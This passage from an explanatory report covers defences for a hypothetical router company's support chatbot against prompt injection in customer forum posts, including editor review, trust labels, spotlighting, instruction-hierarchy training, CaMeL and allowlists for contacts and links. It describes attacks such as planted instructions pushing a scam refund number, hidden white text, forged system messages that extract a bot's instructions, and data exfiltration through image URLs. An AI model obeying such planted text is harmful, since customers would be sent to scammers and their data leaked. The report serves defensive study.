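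The test used 300 questions, a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts and four types of malicious page. Without the filter, the malicious page was among the ten that reached the model in 85 to 94% of cases, depending on the search method. The filter reduced this to 14 to 16%. It also wrongly withheld 0.59 to 0.65% of the harmless results, slightly more than the 0.5% target.

It's unclear how many bad answers this would prevent. In a follow-up test with two small models, the filter removed 83 of 104 malicious pages. But the researchers couldn't confirm that either model had followed a planted instruction even without the filter, so the test couldn't show any improvement.

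The filter may also work less well in a help centre than the main result suggests. Instructions worded like ordinary questions or conversation got through far more often, in up to half of cases with one search method. Passage C could easily be worded that way. Honest forum replies often repeat the question and quote a staff article, which might look like search manipulation. All four types of malicious page had appeared in the development data, and no attacker tried to adapt to the filter. The filter seems more useful as a second check on approved posts than as a replacement for the editor.

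### Whether editors would notice

If an editor spends 30 seconds on each post, 10,000 posts take 83 hours, or about two working weeks. After that, a forum with 50 new posts a day needs less than half an hour daily. Very large communities need much more time. *Towards a Better Modqueue* (2024) cites an estimate that Reddit's volunteer moderators together worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020.

Brindle could shorten the wait by starting with the posts its search would return most often, since many old posts would rarely come up. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, simulated a similar queue for Twitter, in which moderators first saw posts that were already popular and likely to be hateful. Software was poor at identifying hateful tweets but good at ranking them, with about half of the hateful ones in the 3.2% with the highest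 scores. This suggests using a detector to order the queue and leaving the decision to a person.

People make mistakes too. Tonneau and colleagues found that even trained annotators agreed only moderately on what was hateful. Deciding whether a sentence addresses a chatbot should usually be easier, but an editor first has to notice the sentence, which is harder when such sentences are rare. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of people's emails. People detected attacks less accurately when the share was only 1%. In the Brindle example the share is 0.05%, a twentieth of the lowest share tested.

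An editor who has approved thousands of harmless posts will probably start to skim. Brindle could add test posts containing obvious but harmless planted instructions to the queue and remove them before indexing. Editors would then see planted instructions more often, and Brindle would learn what share of the test posts they miss.

### Changes after approval

A customer can post a genuine tip, wait for approval and then edit the post. If the system records approval only for the post's URL, the next scheduled crawl will copy the edited text into the index without anyone reviewing it.

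Approval should therefore apply to a particular text. The system can store the approved text with its hash, a short code that is calculated from the text and changes if the text does. At each crawl, the system recalculates the hash. If it has changed, the assistant keeps using the approved version while the new one waits for an editor. If the post has disappeared, the system should remove it from the index at once, because someone may have deleted it for a good reason.

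A change to the site's stylesheet is less obvious, because it can hide or reveal text in thousands of posts that nobody has edited. If Brindle switches to a dark background, the white sentence in passage D becomes visible. A new design might also hide text that was visible when an editor approved it, so customers could no longer spot and report it. The stored text protects the assistant from sudden changes, but Brindle should repeat the comparison for all posts after a redesign. Images hosted on another site need similar care, because their owner can replace them without editing the post.

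Old posts need review as well as new ones. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions on pages in October 2025, then looked up archived copies of those pages. Of the pages with a copy from about a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an instruction.

None of this helps with plugins that paste the text of the customer's open page straight into the model's input, because they bypass the index and therefore the approval.

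### Hidden text with a legitimate purpose

Some hidden text has a legitimate purpose. Forums fold away long posts, websites include labels for blind customers' screen readers, and images have written descriptions. Liu and Ming note that PDFs keep text separate from appearance partly to support accessibility, searching and copying. A rule that holds every post with hidden text would stop many harmless ones. If hidden text were as common on Brindle's forum as in the GitHub posts described earlier (3.4%), the rule would hold 340 of the 10,000 posts.

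Brindle can handle most of these cases with a few rules. Software can open folded sections before it takes the picture, so the editor sees them. It can ignore labels that come from the site's own template, because customers can't change those. A customer's image description can go to the editor as ordinary text, or Brindle can leave it out of the index. Either way, the description should stay on the page, because blind customers need it.

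### Passages A to D in review

The table shows what happens to the four Brindle posts if an editor reviews each one and software compares the page with the extracted text.

| Passage | What the editor sees on the page | Does the extracted text differ? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A tip about the reset button | No | The editor approves it |
| B | A reply that gives 555-0142 as the refund line | No | The editor approves it unless they check the number |
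| C | A sentence telling the assistant to recommend 555-0142 | No | The editor rejects it if they notice the sentence |
| D | Only the visible text | Yes, it has an extra sentence | The software holds it |

If Brindle built the index from the displayed page instead, the visible part of passage D could go in safely without the hidden sentence.

Passage B contains nothing hidden and no instructions for the assistant, so an editor looking for attacks has no reason to stop at it. An attacker whose other posts keep failing could switch to false content. Brindle can make this harder by having software highlight every phone number, email address and link that isn't on an official list.

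Technical claims are harder to check. Passage A's advice to hold the button for ten seconds is correct, but an editor who doesn't know the router might just as easily approve a reply that says thirty. The same editor might approve a reply that recommends turning off the firewall to stop dropouts. To catch it, Brindle would need an editor who understands routers, and that person's time is harder to get than a moderator's.

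## Labelling content by how far it is trusted

Suppose Brindle's editor has approved passage A, the tip about the reset button, and it is now in the index. When a customer asks about resets, the assistant may receive the tip and a staff article as two plain paragraphs, with nothing to show that a customer wrote one of them. A trust label, stored with each passage, records who wrote the passage and how far the assistant may rely on it.

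A label can record who wrote the text, who checked it, and what the assistant may use it for. A single "trusted" or "untrusted" mark would mix these up, as some texts from Brindle's help centre show.

| Text | Written by | Checked by | The assistant may use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund policy | Staff | The legal team | Policy, phone numbers and links |
| Article on a discontinued router | Staff | Nobody since 2021 | Questions about that router |
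| Passage A | A customer | An editor | Troubleshooting tips |
| A forum reply from this morning | A customer | Nobody | Nothing until an editor approves it |

The record of the check should include what the person checked, because an editor who looked for planted instructions may not have tried the fix on a router.

The last column needs to separate facts from directions. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang and colleagues tested a supplier that published information about its own product and included directions for any AI assistant that read it. The directions changed no facts about the product and contained nothing about the user. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the share of simulated users who chose the supplier's product rose in all 18 combinations tested, by an average of 34 to 77 percentage points depending on the environment. Real customers may be harder to sway than simulated ones.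 The supplier was entitled to describe its product, so a label that recorded only "supplier, may describe its product" would have been accurate but wouldn't have ruled out the directions.

### From the forum to the chunk

The publishing system is the best place to create the label, because the forum software records which account posted the text, and a customer can't change that record through what they write in a post. Each log entry in the prototype from *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2025) contains the type of source, how trustworthy it is and a short hash of the content. Brindle could add the account, the date and the editor's name.

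The label can then get lost in several places. A connector may import forum posts under the same heading as staff articles, as Aisera's does. The software that splits the text into chunks may put the end of a staff article and the first comment below it in the same chunk. Brindle can prevent this by splitting the text wherever the author changes, or it can give a mixed chunk the label of its least trusted part.

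Systems can also lose track of a text's origin during vector search. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies this problem and calls for research on preventing it. A passage's vector has no separate entry for the author. A simple help centre can fix this fairly easily by storing the label beside the vector and fetching the two together. This is harder if other software merges or rewrites the passages before the model receives them.

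#### Finding customer text on a mixed page

A scraper that reads only finished web pages doesn't have the forum's records. It sees a product description, a list of specifications and 20 reviews as one page of text. Kaya and colleagues built a tool called UGCBuster for this situation (UGC stands for user-generated content). It relies on the fact that websites usually keep customers' text in particular containers, the nested boxes that make up a page's HTML:

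1. The tool groups the text on a site by its position in the HTML, so that all the review texts fall into one group and all the product descriptions into another.
2. It asks a language model which groups look like customers' text. Typical signs are usernames, dates, ratings and questions followed by answers.
3. It finds the largest container that holds each set of customer text, merges any that overlap, and adds a confidence score.
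4. It produces a list of the containers, with evidence and samples, that the site's owner can use to exclude or label the text.

The researchers tried it on three pages from each of ten online shops. It found the right containers every time and made one false identification. At about $0.05 per page, processing a 2,000-page site would cost about $100, and probably less if many pages share a template.

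The test covered only ten shops, and a tool that fails on one site in five would have about an 11% chance of handling all ten correctly. The shops were also ordinary, with no attacker trying to pass off a comment as a product description. UGCBuster's model reads the customers' text to classify it, so an attacker could aim a planted instruction at that model too. A company that runs its own forum should use the forum's records and keep a tool like this for pages where it has no such records.

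### From the model input to the answer

The software can label a passage by putting a few words in front of it, such as "forum reply, customer, approved for troubleshooting", before sending it to the model. A customer could type the same words, or "official Brindle policy", at the start of a post, so the software has to remove anything that looks like a label before it adds the real one.

It also has to keep the labels away from the customer's browser. Eight of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied, used on about 8,000 websites, let the browser send back the earlier conversation with its message roles and didn't check it for changes, so a visitor could forge a system message. In tests on 300 live chatbots, asking for the confidential instructions worked in 1% of cases, and adding a forged system message first raised that to 56%. The maker of the most popular plugin has since moved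 the conversation history to its own server. These attacks were direct prompt injection, but a forged trust label would cause similar trouble.

Message roles are crude trust labels, and many plugins misuse even these. Seven of them, for example, pass customer text to the model in the system role.

The customer sees the label in the answer, for example "From a community member: hold the reset button for ten seconds." Brindle could have the model give the number of the passage behind each statement, and have ordinary software look up and print that passage's label. The model then can't change the label's wording, although it may still cite the wrong passage. This would also distinguish forum links from documentation links more clearly, as the community manager in the earlier example asked.

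It's hard to know how much such a label would protect people. A customer with a broken connection may try whatever the chatbot suggests, and "community member" may sound reassuring. The label seems most useful for advice that could cause serious problems if wrong, where a careful reader would look for a second source.

#### Tracing a bad answer

Finally, Brindle would log each answer with the question, the passages the model received, their labels and the version of each text.

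In the earlier example, the search picked passage C for 200 customers a month, and the model followed it for ten of them. Suppose one of those ten complains that the assistant gave her the number 555-0142. With a log, an employee can open her answer, see that passage C was in the input, list the 200 answers that had it in their input, and search them for the number. Brindle can then delete the post and warn the other nine customers, if it knows who they are.

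Kaya and colleagues report that site owners could still find the retrieved passages in the model provider's logs for five of the 13 plugins that don't show them to owners, but the owners would have to know to look there.

Logs of support conversations contain personal data. The log in *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* stores hashes instead of sensitive text, but nobody can reconstruct a deleted post from its hash, so Brindle would need to keep the approved version of each post elsewhere for as long as it might have to investigate.

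### Labels the model is asked to respect

A label in the input only has an effect if something acts on it. The simpler approach is to explain the labels to the model and rely on it to follow them. Researchers have tried to make this reliable, first by changing the input text and later by training the model.

#### Marking the text

A delimiter is a marker placed before and after a passage, with an instruction not to obey anything in between. The tags in the water-bottle experiment were delimiters. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) compared delimiters with two stronger kinds of marking. They wrote 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to answer with a single keyword, and gave them to OpenAI's 2023 models.

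When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, the attack worked in about 60% of cases without a defence and about half as often with delimiters. A second method, datamarking, replaces every space with a special character, so passage A becomes "hold^the^reset^button". It reduced the rate to about 3% for summaries and 8% for answering questions. The third method converts the whole passage into a code such as base64, which capable models can read. The attack never worked on summaries with this method, and worked in 1.8% of the question-answering cases.

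Hines and colleagues advise against using delimiters alone, since an attacker who learns the company's marker can write it into his own text. Datamarking did not measurably harm the model's other work. Encoding caused GPT-3.5 to make many more mistakes, though GPT-4 still performed well. A help centre that uses encoding should check error codes and phone numbers in particular.

These methods may not work quite as their inventors intended. Google tested a version that inserts a marker every eight characters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) attributes its effect mainly to the markers breaking up the words of the attack, which makes the model less likely to recognise them as an instruction. If that is right, the marker works more by garbling the text than by identifying who wrote it. The results would then be weak evidence that a model will act on an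 ordinary label such as "customer".

#### Training the model

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) proposed structured queries, in which the application hands over its instructions and its data separately. Software joins the two with special separators and deletes any imitations of them from the data. The researchers then trained the model on examples in which the data contained an extra instruction and the correct answer ignored it. With Llama and Mistral models, every attack written by hand succeeded less than 2% of the time. Two kinds of attack optimised by a program succeeded more often. On Llama, the success rate of one fell from 97% to 9%, and that of the other only from 97% to 58%.

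Structured queries have two levels, instructions and data, while the instruction hierarchy, the ranking of message roles described earlier, has more. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow a lower-ranking instruction if it fits the higher ones, and otherwise to answer as if the instruction were absent. They trained it to ignore every instruction in web pages and other tool output. Some of the training attacks came from a second model that they had rewarded for fooling the first. One of these attacks was a polite request to include a link to a certain website, which is close to what passage C does. The trained model resisted attacks much better, but it sometimes refused harmless requests.

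OpenAI's newer training method, which Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe, states the rule for conflicts exactly. The software starts with all possible answers and goes down the ranks from system to developer, user and tool. At each rank i, Cᵢ is the set of answers that satisfy that rank's instructions, and Bᵢ is the set still allowed:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one answer is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

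So an instruction counts only if it is compatible with everything above it. (This is the definition of correct behaviour, and the model learns to approximate it.)

Read literally, that rule would allow the assistant to follow passage C. Brindle's system message tells the assistant to help customers, the customer asks how to get a refund, and an answer that recommends 555-0142 is compatible with both. The rule would exclude passage C if Brindle's own instructions named the official refund line and forbade any other. The stricter rule that Wallace and colleagues used for tool output would exclude it even without those instructions. A company that relies on the hierarchy should therefore put its own rules about refunds and contacts in the system message, so that a planted instruction would conflict with them.

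Training with the new method raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection, but only from 88% to 91% on a public one. The model got slightly worse at ordinary conversation, beating an older model in 66% of comparisons instead of 71%. As with other published defences, people who adapted their attacks to the method still sometimes succeeded.

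#### Several levels inside one message

Since Brindle's refund policy and passage C arrive in the same role, the assistant has to tell them apart by a written label inside the message.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar form of labelling in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*. They put conflicting instructions into a single message, tagged each with a number for its rank, and explained the numbers to the model. The test had 853 tasks with up to 12 ranks. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 42.7% of them correctly. GPT-5.4 completed 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two ranks.

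The form of the label mattered too. When the researchers switched to a different style of number with the same meaning, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored about eight percentage points lower on the coding tasks. Changing the numbers slightly while keeping their order reversed the result on at least 8% of the tasks for five of six models.

The models would do better in a help centre than these scores suggest. Each coding task had about six winning instructions, and the model had to follow all of them. A model that gets each one right 90% of the time would pass only 53% of such tasks. Brindle needs perhaps three levels: staff text, approved customer text and unapproved customer text. But the test contained no attacks, and an attacker would make the task harder. The practical lesson is to use few levels with plain names and to test the exact wording, because a small change in wording can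 have a large effect.

Developers are now trying to train models to distinguish more levels of trust. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a method for five levels and describes earlier published recipes as stopping at three or four. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) goes further and changes the model's architecture. The application assigns an origin to every token, and the model is supposed to prevent the least trusted tokens from acting as instructions, whatever they contain. This is closer to what a help centre needs, but using it requires modifying the model, and most companies rent theirs from a provider.

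### Labels that code enforces

Ordinary software can also act on a label without asking the model to respect it. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, CaMeL uses two models and keeps the one that plans away from untrusted text. Suppose a Brindle customer asks the assistant to email her the steps for a reset:

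1. The planning model receives only her request. It writes a short program that searches the help centre, extracts the steps and emails them to her address.
2. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the retrieved passages and extracts the steps.
3. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan. It tags every value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the action.

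A forum reply with an instruction to change a customer's email address reaches only the second model, which can't add a step to the plan. The tags deal with a subtler attack, in which a correct plan is carried out with the wrong data. If the address for an email had come from a forum reply, the policy could refuse to send the email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the method works without any change to the model, which suits companies that rent their model.

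This design makes the assistant less flexible because the planning model has to choose the steps before any model reads the help centre's text. That works for looking up an order, but troubleshooting often depends on what the article says and what happens when the customer tries it. Somebody also has to write the policies, and a strict one will block legitimate requests, such as sending a form to an address that appears only on the forum. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that the plans are written in a restricted form of the programming language Python, and that some of its features make it hard to prove in advance where information will go.

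A typical help centre could get part of the benefit from two simpler rules:

- *Search by permitted use.* For questions about refunds, accounts or safety, the search looks only at staff text. The model can't follow a planted instruction that it never receives. The weak point is the software that sorts the questions, because a customer may ask about a reset and a refund in the same sentence.
- *No account tools near customer text.* If any customer-written passage is in the model's input, the software switches off the tools that change accounts or send messages.

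The second rule needs to last beyond a single answer. The assistant's reply becomes part of the conversation, and it may repeat something from the forum. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) sets out a precise way to handle this, though as a specification and without measurements. Any text that the system derives from other texts receives the tags of all of them:

tags of the new text = tags of source 1 ∪ tags of source 2 ∪ …

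Under that rule, the tools would stay off for the rest of the conversation. Brindle could get round this by starting a fresh model for the account change and giving it only the customer's own request.

An existing assistant may be hard to rebuild in this way, so a company could instead add a monitor that checks each tool call from outside. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a monitor called Progent, which checks the tool's name and the details of the call but doesn't track where the details came from. A call that replaces a customer's email address with another valid one might pass these checks. Tracking the origin of the details would help, but a monitor with access only to the tools' inputs and outputs can't observe how the model turned a forum reply into an email address. The paper leaves open whether a monitor can track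 origins without access to the inside of the model.

CaMeL's policy checks actions, so it has nothing to check when an assistant can only write text. The second model could still extract 555-0142 from passage C as the refund number, and the answer would include it. To stop this, the company has to treat giving out a phone number as an action and allow it only when the number comes from text written by staff, which is a form of restricted recommendation.

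### Why labels do less against false content

A model that respected labels perfectly would ignore the attacker's sentence in passage C, because the label lets it take troubleshooting facts from the post but no instructions. It would also ignore the sentence in passage D, because the label covers the whole post, including white text that readers can't see. Labels are therefore a useful backup when an editor approves passage D because the page looks harmless.

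Labelling doesn't make passage B harmless, because the passage contains no instruction for the model to ignore. The label correctly records that a customer wrote it, but Brindle indexed customers' posts so that the assistant would use facts from them. Passage C can still do harm in the same way as passage B. Even if the model ignores the instruction in passage C, it has read a sentence that connects 555-0142 with refunds, and it may repeat the number as information.

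Labels can help with passage B when a staff article contradicts it. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested models on conflicting facts from named kinds of source and found that they generally preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals. A company's own articles weren't among the sources, but a model would plausibly prefer an official Brindle page to a forum user in the same way. It can only do so if the search found the official page, not if the forum reply is the only passage with a refund number. The attacker can also write that he got the number from Brindle's support team, which makes the source sound more reliable without changing the label.

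### Hard cases

#### A staff article that quotes a customer

An employee writes an article on common connection problems and pastes in a helpful forum reply. The publishing system labels the whole article as staff text, so anything the customer planted in the reply now counts as the company's own writing. With passage D, the employee might copy the white sentence along with the visible tip without noticing it.

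Pasting as plain text solves the last problem because it turns the white sentence black, so the employee can see it. For the rest, Brindle could require staff to mark quotations so that the software can give each one the label of its original author. This works only if staff remember to mark them, but a periodic search for forum sentences that also appear in staff articles would find most of those they forget.

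#### A summary that mixes sources

Many support teams use AI to turn old tickets and forum threads into draft articles. Under the rule in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, each draft inherits the tags of all its sources. A cautious company would then treat the draft as no more trustworthy than its least trusted source.

That is safe, but low trust levels spread quickly. One sentence from a forum would lower a ten-page staff summary to the trust level of a forum post, and after a few rounds of summarising, hardly any text might count as staff text. Brindle can avoid much of this by summarising staff articles and community posts separately and keeping them in separate chunks. If an employee checks a mixed summary line by line, the company can reasonably record that check and allow more uses. The label should still list the original sources, in case one later turns out to be malicious.

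#### A trusted contributor's stolen account

Forums often have a few customers who answer hundreds of questions, and it makes sense to trust them more. Zhang and colleagues mention an author's track record as one possible basis for setting ranks. But the label applies to an account, and someone else may now be using it.

The tags in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* include the channel, the person and the device, and the system's owner decides which combinations of person and device to trust. A post from an unfamiliar device would then lose the contributor's special status and wait for an editor. This doesn't help if someone who has taken over the contributor's account uses the contributor's own computer, or if the attacker built up a good reputation with a year of honest tips. Posts from honest contributors who buy a new phone would also have to wait.

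Limiting the privileges that come with a good reputation is probably more effective. A trusted contributor might have troubleshooting tips approved faster, but still not be allowed to supply phone numbers or policies. If Brindle learns that an account was stolen, it can use the labels to withdraw everything posted from that account since the theft, and the log to find which customers received answers based on those posts.

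#### A correct fix that staff lack

After a software update, Brindle's routers need a 30-second reset. A customer works this out and posts it on the forum, but the staff article still gives 10 seconds. When another customer asks how to reset her router, a model that prefers text labelled as staff-written will give her the old advice. A strict rule that excludes customer text would have the same result.

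Dates help a little. If the forum reply is newer than the update and the article is older, the assistant could give both: "Brindle's guide recommends ten seconds. A community member reports that 30 seconds works after the latest update." Trying both resets takes the customer only half a minute. If the advice is to turn off the firewall, or involves electricity, the assistant should not pass it on until staff have tested it.

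The support team can use the log to find which community fixes appear most often in answers, so that an engineer tests those first. If the 30-second reset works, staff correct the article and record the test in the forum reply's label, which still names the customer as the reply's author.

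## Restricting what the assistant may recommend

A model that ignores every planted instruction may still repeat the number in passage B as a fact. Brindle can prevent this by controlling what goes into an answer, whatever the model has read. Under restricted recommendation, the assistant may recommend only the phone numbers, links, downloads, products and actions that staff have approved.

This is practical because a company can list its own contacts and pages in advance, whereas nobody can list every true statement about routers. Brindle probably has a dozen phone numbers and email addresses and a few hundred official pages.

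### A register and a check

Staff keep the approved items in a register. A few of Brindle's entries might look like this:

| Entry | Approved value | Use | Owner | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund-line | 555-0100 | Refunds | Billing team | 1 March |
| returns-form | The returns form on Brindle's site | Refunds and exchanges | Billing team | 1 March |
| update-page | The official download page | Router software | Engineers | After each release |

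When a customer asks how to get a refund, the answer goes through five steps:

1. The model receives the names and uses of the entries, but not the numbers or addresses. It drafts an answer with "refund-line" where the phone number should go.
2. Software searches the draft for anything a customer could use as a contact, such as a phone number, an email address or a web address, including addresses behind link text and images.
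3. It normalises what it finds, meaning that it converts different ways of writing the same thing into one form. "555 0142" and "(555) 0142" both become 5550142.
4. It compares each result with the register. The model had no reason to write out a contact itself, so one that isn't in the register is a sign that something has gone wrong.
5. If the draft passes, the software fills in the approved values and shows the answer. If not, it discards the draft, shows the customer the official refund page or offers her a person to talk to, and logs the event for staff.

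Removing only the bad number in step 5 would keep more of the answer, but the rest may come from the same forum reply. The check also has to finish before the customer sees anything. Many chatbots display an answer word by word as the model writes it, and a customer could copy a number before the software removed it.

Passages B, C and D all fail at step 4. The check works the same way for a false statement, a visible instruction and a hidden one, because it doesn't depend on why the model wrote 555-0142. In the earlier example, the model followed passage C for ten customers a month, and all ten would now get the official refund page. Passage A passes because "ten seconds" isn't a contact.

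The model can still choose the wrong entry, such as the sales line for a refund request, but the customer at least reaches a department at Brindle.

### Rules in the prompt

The easiest way to apply this control is to add a sentence to the system message that lists the approved contacts and forbids all others. Kaya and colleagues ran the closest test of such a rule when they had a language model rewrite the instructions for their chatbot's tools. The model added a general rule to ignore any text that told the chatbot to use a tool or change the details of a tool call, and it added specific rules for each tool. The rule for a tool that posted notifications in a company's Slack workspace was to use only the channel and topics that staff had set.

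When the researchers repeated their experiments with the new instructions, attack success rates fell by 40 to 75%. That is a good result for a few added sentences, but 25 to 60% of the attacks that used to work still would. If a rule about phone numbers worked equally well, between two and six Brindle customers a month would get the scammer's number, down from ten. The paper's reviewers also noted that it is still unclear how well the defence works against attackers who adapt to it.

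Ordinary code could have enforced the Slack rule completely. The notification tool could refuse any channel except the one in its settings, however persuasive the planted text was. Code could also enforce the rule on phone numbers, so Brindle should use the prompt rule only alongside a code check. The prompt rule would still be useful because a model that usually follows it produces fewer drafts for the software to discard.

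### Link controls that vendors already offer

Several vendors enforce a rule like this for links. Since 8 September 2025, Salesforce's Agentforce has blocked any outside link that an administrator hasn't approved, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI Against Prompt*. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that in the Salesforce web app's chat, software replaces each unapproved address with a notice before the answer appears.

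The rule covers images as well as links. A browser requests an image as soon as it displays the answer, without a click, and the image's address can carry data to whoever runs the server. The customer data in the ForcedLeak test leaked this way, according to The Hacker News.

Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building chatbots, has a simpler control. According to Microsoft's *Control image rendering and embedded URLs*, administrators can either allow all images and clickable links or block them all. Blocking everything is safe, but a support assistant that can't link to the returns form is much less useful.

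#### What counts as an approved link

*Untrusted URL monitoring*, in the documentation for the workplace search assistant Glean, describes a check for links that the model has invented or that come from sources the company hasn't approved. Depending on the settings, the check either logs these links or removes those it rates as medium risk or higher.

A company can also configure Glean to trust any link that a tool returned. A help centre's search is a tool, and its results may include forum replies. If Brindle trusted links from every tool, a phishing link in a forum reply would pass once the search returned it. Brindle would have to limit that trust to a search that covers only staff articles.

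Another setting controls whether a link must match an approved address exactly or only share its domain. Exact matching is safer because it also blocks a genuine address with a customer's details added to the end.

Glean always accepts domains that the user typed. That seems reasonable in an office, but a support customer who pastes a link may be asking whether it's a scam. Brindle's software could look up the link or a phone number in the register and give her the result.

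#### OpenAI's alternative to a list

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites isn't enough for ChatGPT. Many legitimate sites have redirects, so a link can start on a trusted site and end on an attacker's. A strict list also produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

OpenAI instead checks whether its own web crawler, which has no access to conversations, has already found the exact address on the public web. If it has, ChatGPT can open the page automatically. Otherwise, ChatGPT looks for another site or warns the user before opening the page.

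This check would probably catch the earlier example of a link containing a Brindle customer's order details, because that address wouldn't exist until the model wrote it. It wouldn't catch an ordinary phishing page that a scammer had published publicly, and OpenAI says the check doesn't guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy. The objection about too many warnings is weaker for a help centre, because Brindle's assistant needs only a small part of the web, whereas ChatGPT has to deal with all of it. The objection about redirects still applies, so Brindle's software should follow each approved link to its final page.

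#### Where the checks don't reach

A check protects only the places where developers have installed it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* reports that an early version of OpenAI's link check was missing from the macOS and iOS apps. Brindle would need the same check on its website, in its phone app and on any answers the assistant emails.

Link checks also don't restrict the assistant's other actions. PromptArmor notes that Agentforce's use of tools needs separate protection, such as human approval. In April 2026, seven months after Salesforce's link rule took effect, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) recorded new flaws in Agentforce and Copilot Studio. The firm Capsule Security had found that attackers could extract company data from both through public forms, and both vendors issued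 patches.

For actions, a confirmation step serves the same purpose as the register. When ChatGPT is about to send something it learned in the conversation to an outside party, OpenAI either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks her to confirm. OpenAI designed this for cases where an attack has already manipulated the model. Brindle could likewise show a customer the old and new email addresses side by side before changing her account.

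None of these link controls checks phone numbers in answers, so a company that wants such a check may have to build it. The basic version is a short program, but handling the hard cases below makes it longer.

### Stricter rules for riskier questions

It makes sense to base the rules for what the assistant may recommend on how much harm a wrong answer could do. A customer who gets a wrong tip about a reset button loses half a minute, but she may lose her savings if the assistant gives her the wrong phone number for refunds.

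| Subject of the question or answer | Text the assistant may use | If staff text has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds and payments | Staff only | Official page or a person |
| Passwords and account changes | Staff only | Official page or a person |
| Electricity, firewalls and other safety matters | Staff only | A person who knows the product |
| Tips that are easy to undo | Staff text and approved community posts, with a label | A community tip, labelled as such |
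| Choosing a product | Staff text, with reviews quoted as customers' opinions | The official product list |

Contacts and links come from the register in every row, because a customer who only wants a reset tip could lose as much money as any other customer by calling a scammer.

The weak point of this approach is that software has to sort the questions. Brindle can reduce the risk by also sorting the draft answer and applying the stricter of the two results. If a customer asks about a reset and the draft discusses refunds, the refund rules apply, and the software has the model write a new answer using only staff text.

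Checking product names takes more judgement than checking phone numbers. The check can't reject every rival's name, because a customer may ask whether her Brindle router works with another company's modem, and the assistant has to name the modem to answer. Brindle could instead have software generate the "recommended for you" links from its own catalogue and let the model mention other products in the text. A planted instruction might still get a favourable sentence about a rival's product into an answer, but the answer wouldn't include a link to buy that product.

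### Hard cases

#### An approved domain that hosts customers' posts

Brindle's forum is on its own website, so if the register approves the whole domain, the assistant may link to the thread that contains passage B. The customer will then find 555-0142 there under Brindle's logo. The list of sources under an answer can also lead the customer to that thread.

Vendors' default settings and examples make this mistake easy. Freshdesk's help-desk software has an allowed list for links that support staff send in tickets. The company's own support portal is permanently on that list, so if the portal includes a forum, links to customers' posts will pass. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses the Google Docs address as its example of a site to approve. Approving it lets the assistant link to the company's own documents, but anyone can create a document on the same site.

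PromptArmor therefore advises against patterns that approve sites with user-generated content. The safest entry is an exact page. If Brindle wants the assistant to link to a helpful forum thread, an editor can approve that thread, but the approval should lapse when somebody replies.

(Glean's list of addresses that are always safe includes jsDelivr and unpkg, two services that deliver files from software packages anyone can publish. Glean exempts them because they appear in code that the model writes. A router company's chatbot has little need for the exemption.)

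#### An approved domain that expires

The expired domain in the ForcedLeak test was on Agentforce's approved list, so the check did exactly what the list required.

Brindle can have a program look up the registration date of every outside domain in the register each week and suspend any that is about to expire. The owner named in the register then confirms or removes it. Phone numbers need the same care, since a phone company may give a disconnected support number to somebody else, and an outdated entry could then connect customers to a stranger.

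Every outside domain adds to this work, so a short register is safer as well as easier to maintain.

#### A number written in words

A draft may give a phone number as "five five five, oh one four two". A check that looks only for digits will miss it, but a customer can still dial it. The normalising step has to convert number words, keypad letters, and digits from other scripts into ordinary digits. It should also delete invisible characters and join digits that the model has spread over several lines.

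The more forms it recognises, the more false alarms it produces, because order numbers, serial numbers and error codes can look like phone numbers. Brindle can allow order numbers that exactly match one in the customer's account and error codes on the engineers' list.

Some contacts contain no number or address, such as a username on a messaging app or advice to search the web for a certain company name. No list of formats will cover all of these. For refund questions, Brindle could avoid the problem by having staff write the paragraph about whom to contact and letting the model only select it. A forum post then couldn't alter the text the customer gets.

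#### A useful link to another company

If a customer's connection drops because her internet provider has a fault, the best help would be a link to the provider's status page. If that page isn't in the register, the assistant can't give her the link, but it can tell her to check with her provider using the contact details on her bill.

Staff can use the log to find the links that the check blocks most often and add the good ones to the allowed list. Freshdesk accepts up to 50 custom domains on one plan and 100 on another, which suggests how long such a list might get.

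Freshdesk also offers a warning instead of blocking, so an employee can look at the domain and decide. This suits trained staff better than customers, who have good reason to ignore a warning about a link from Brindle's own assistant.

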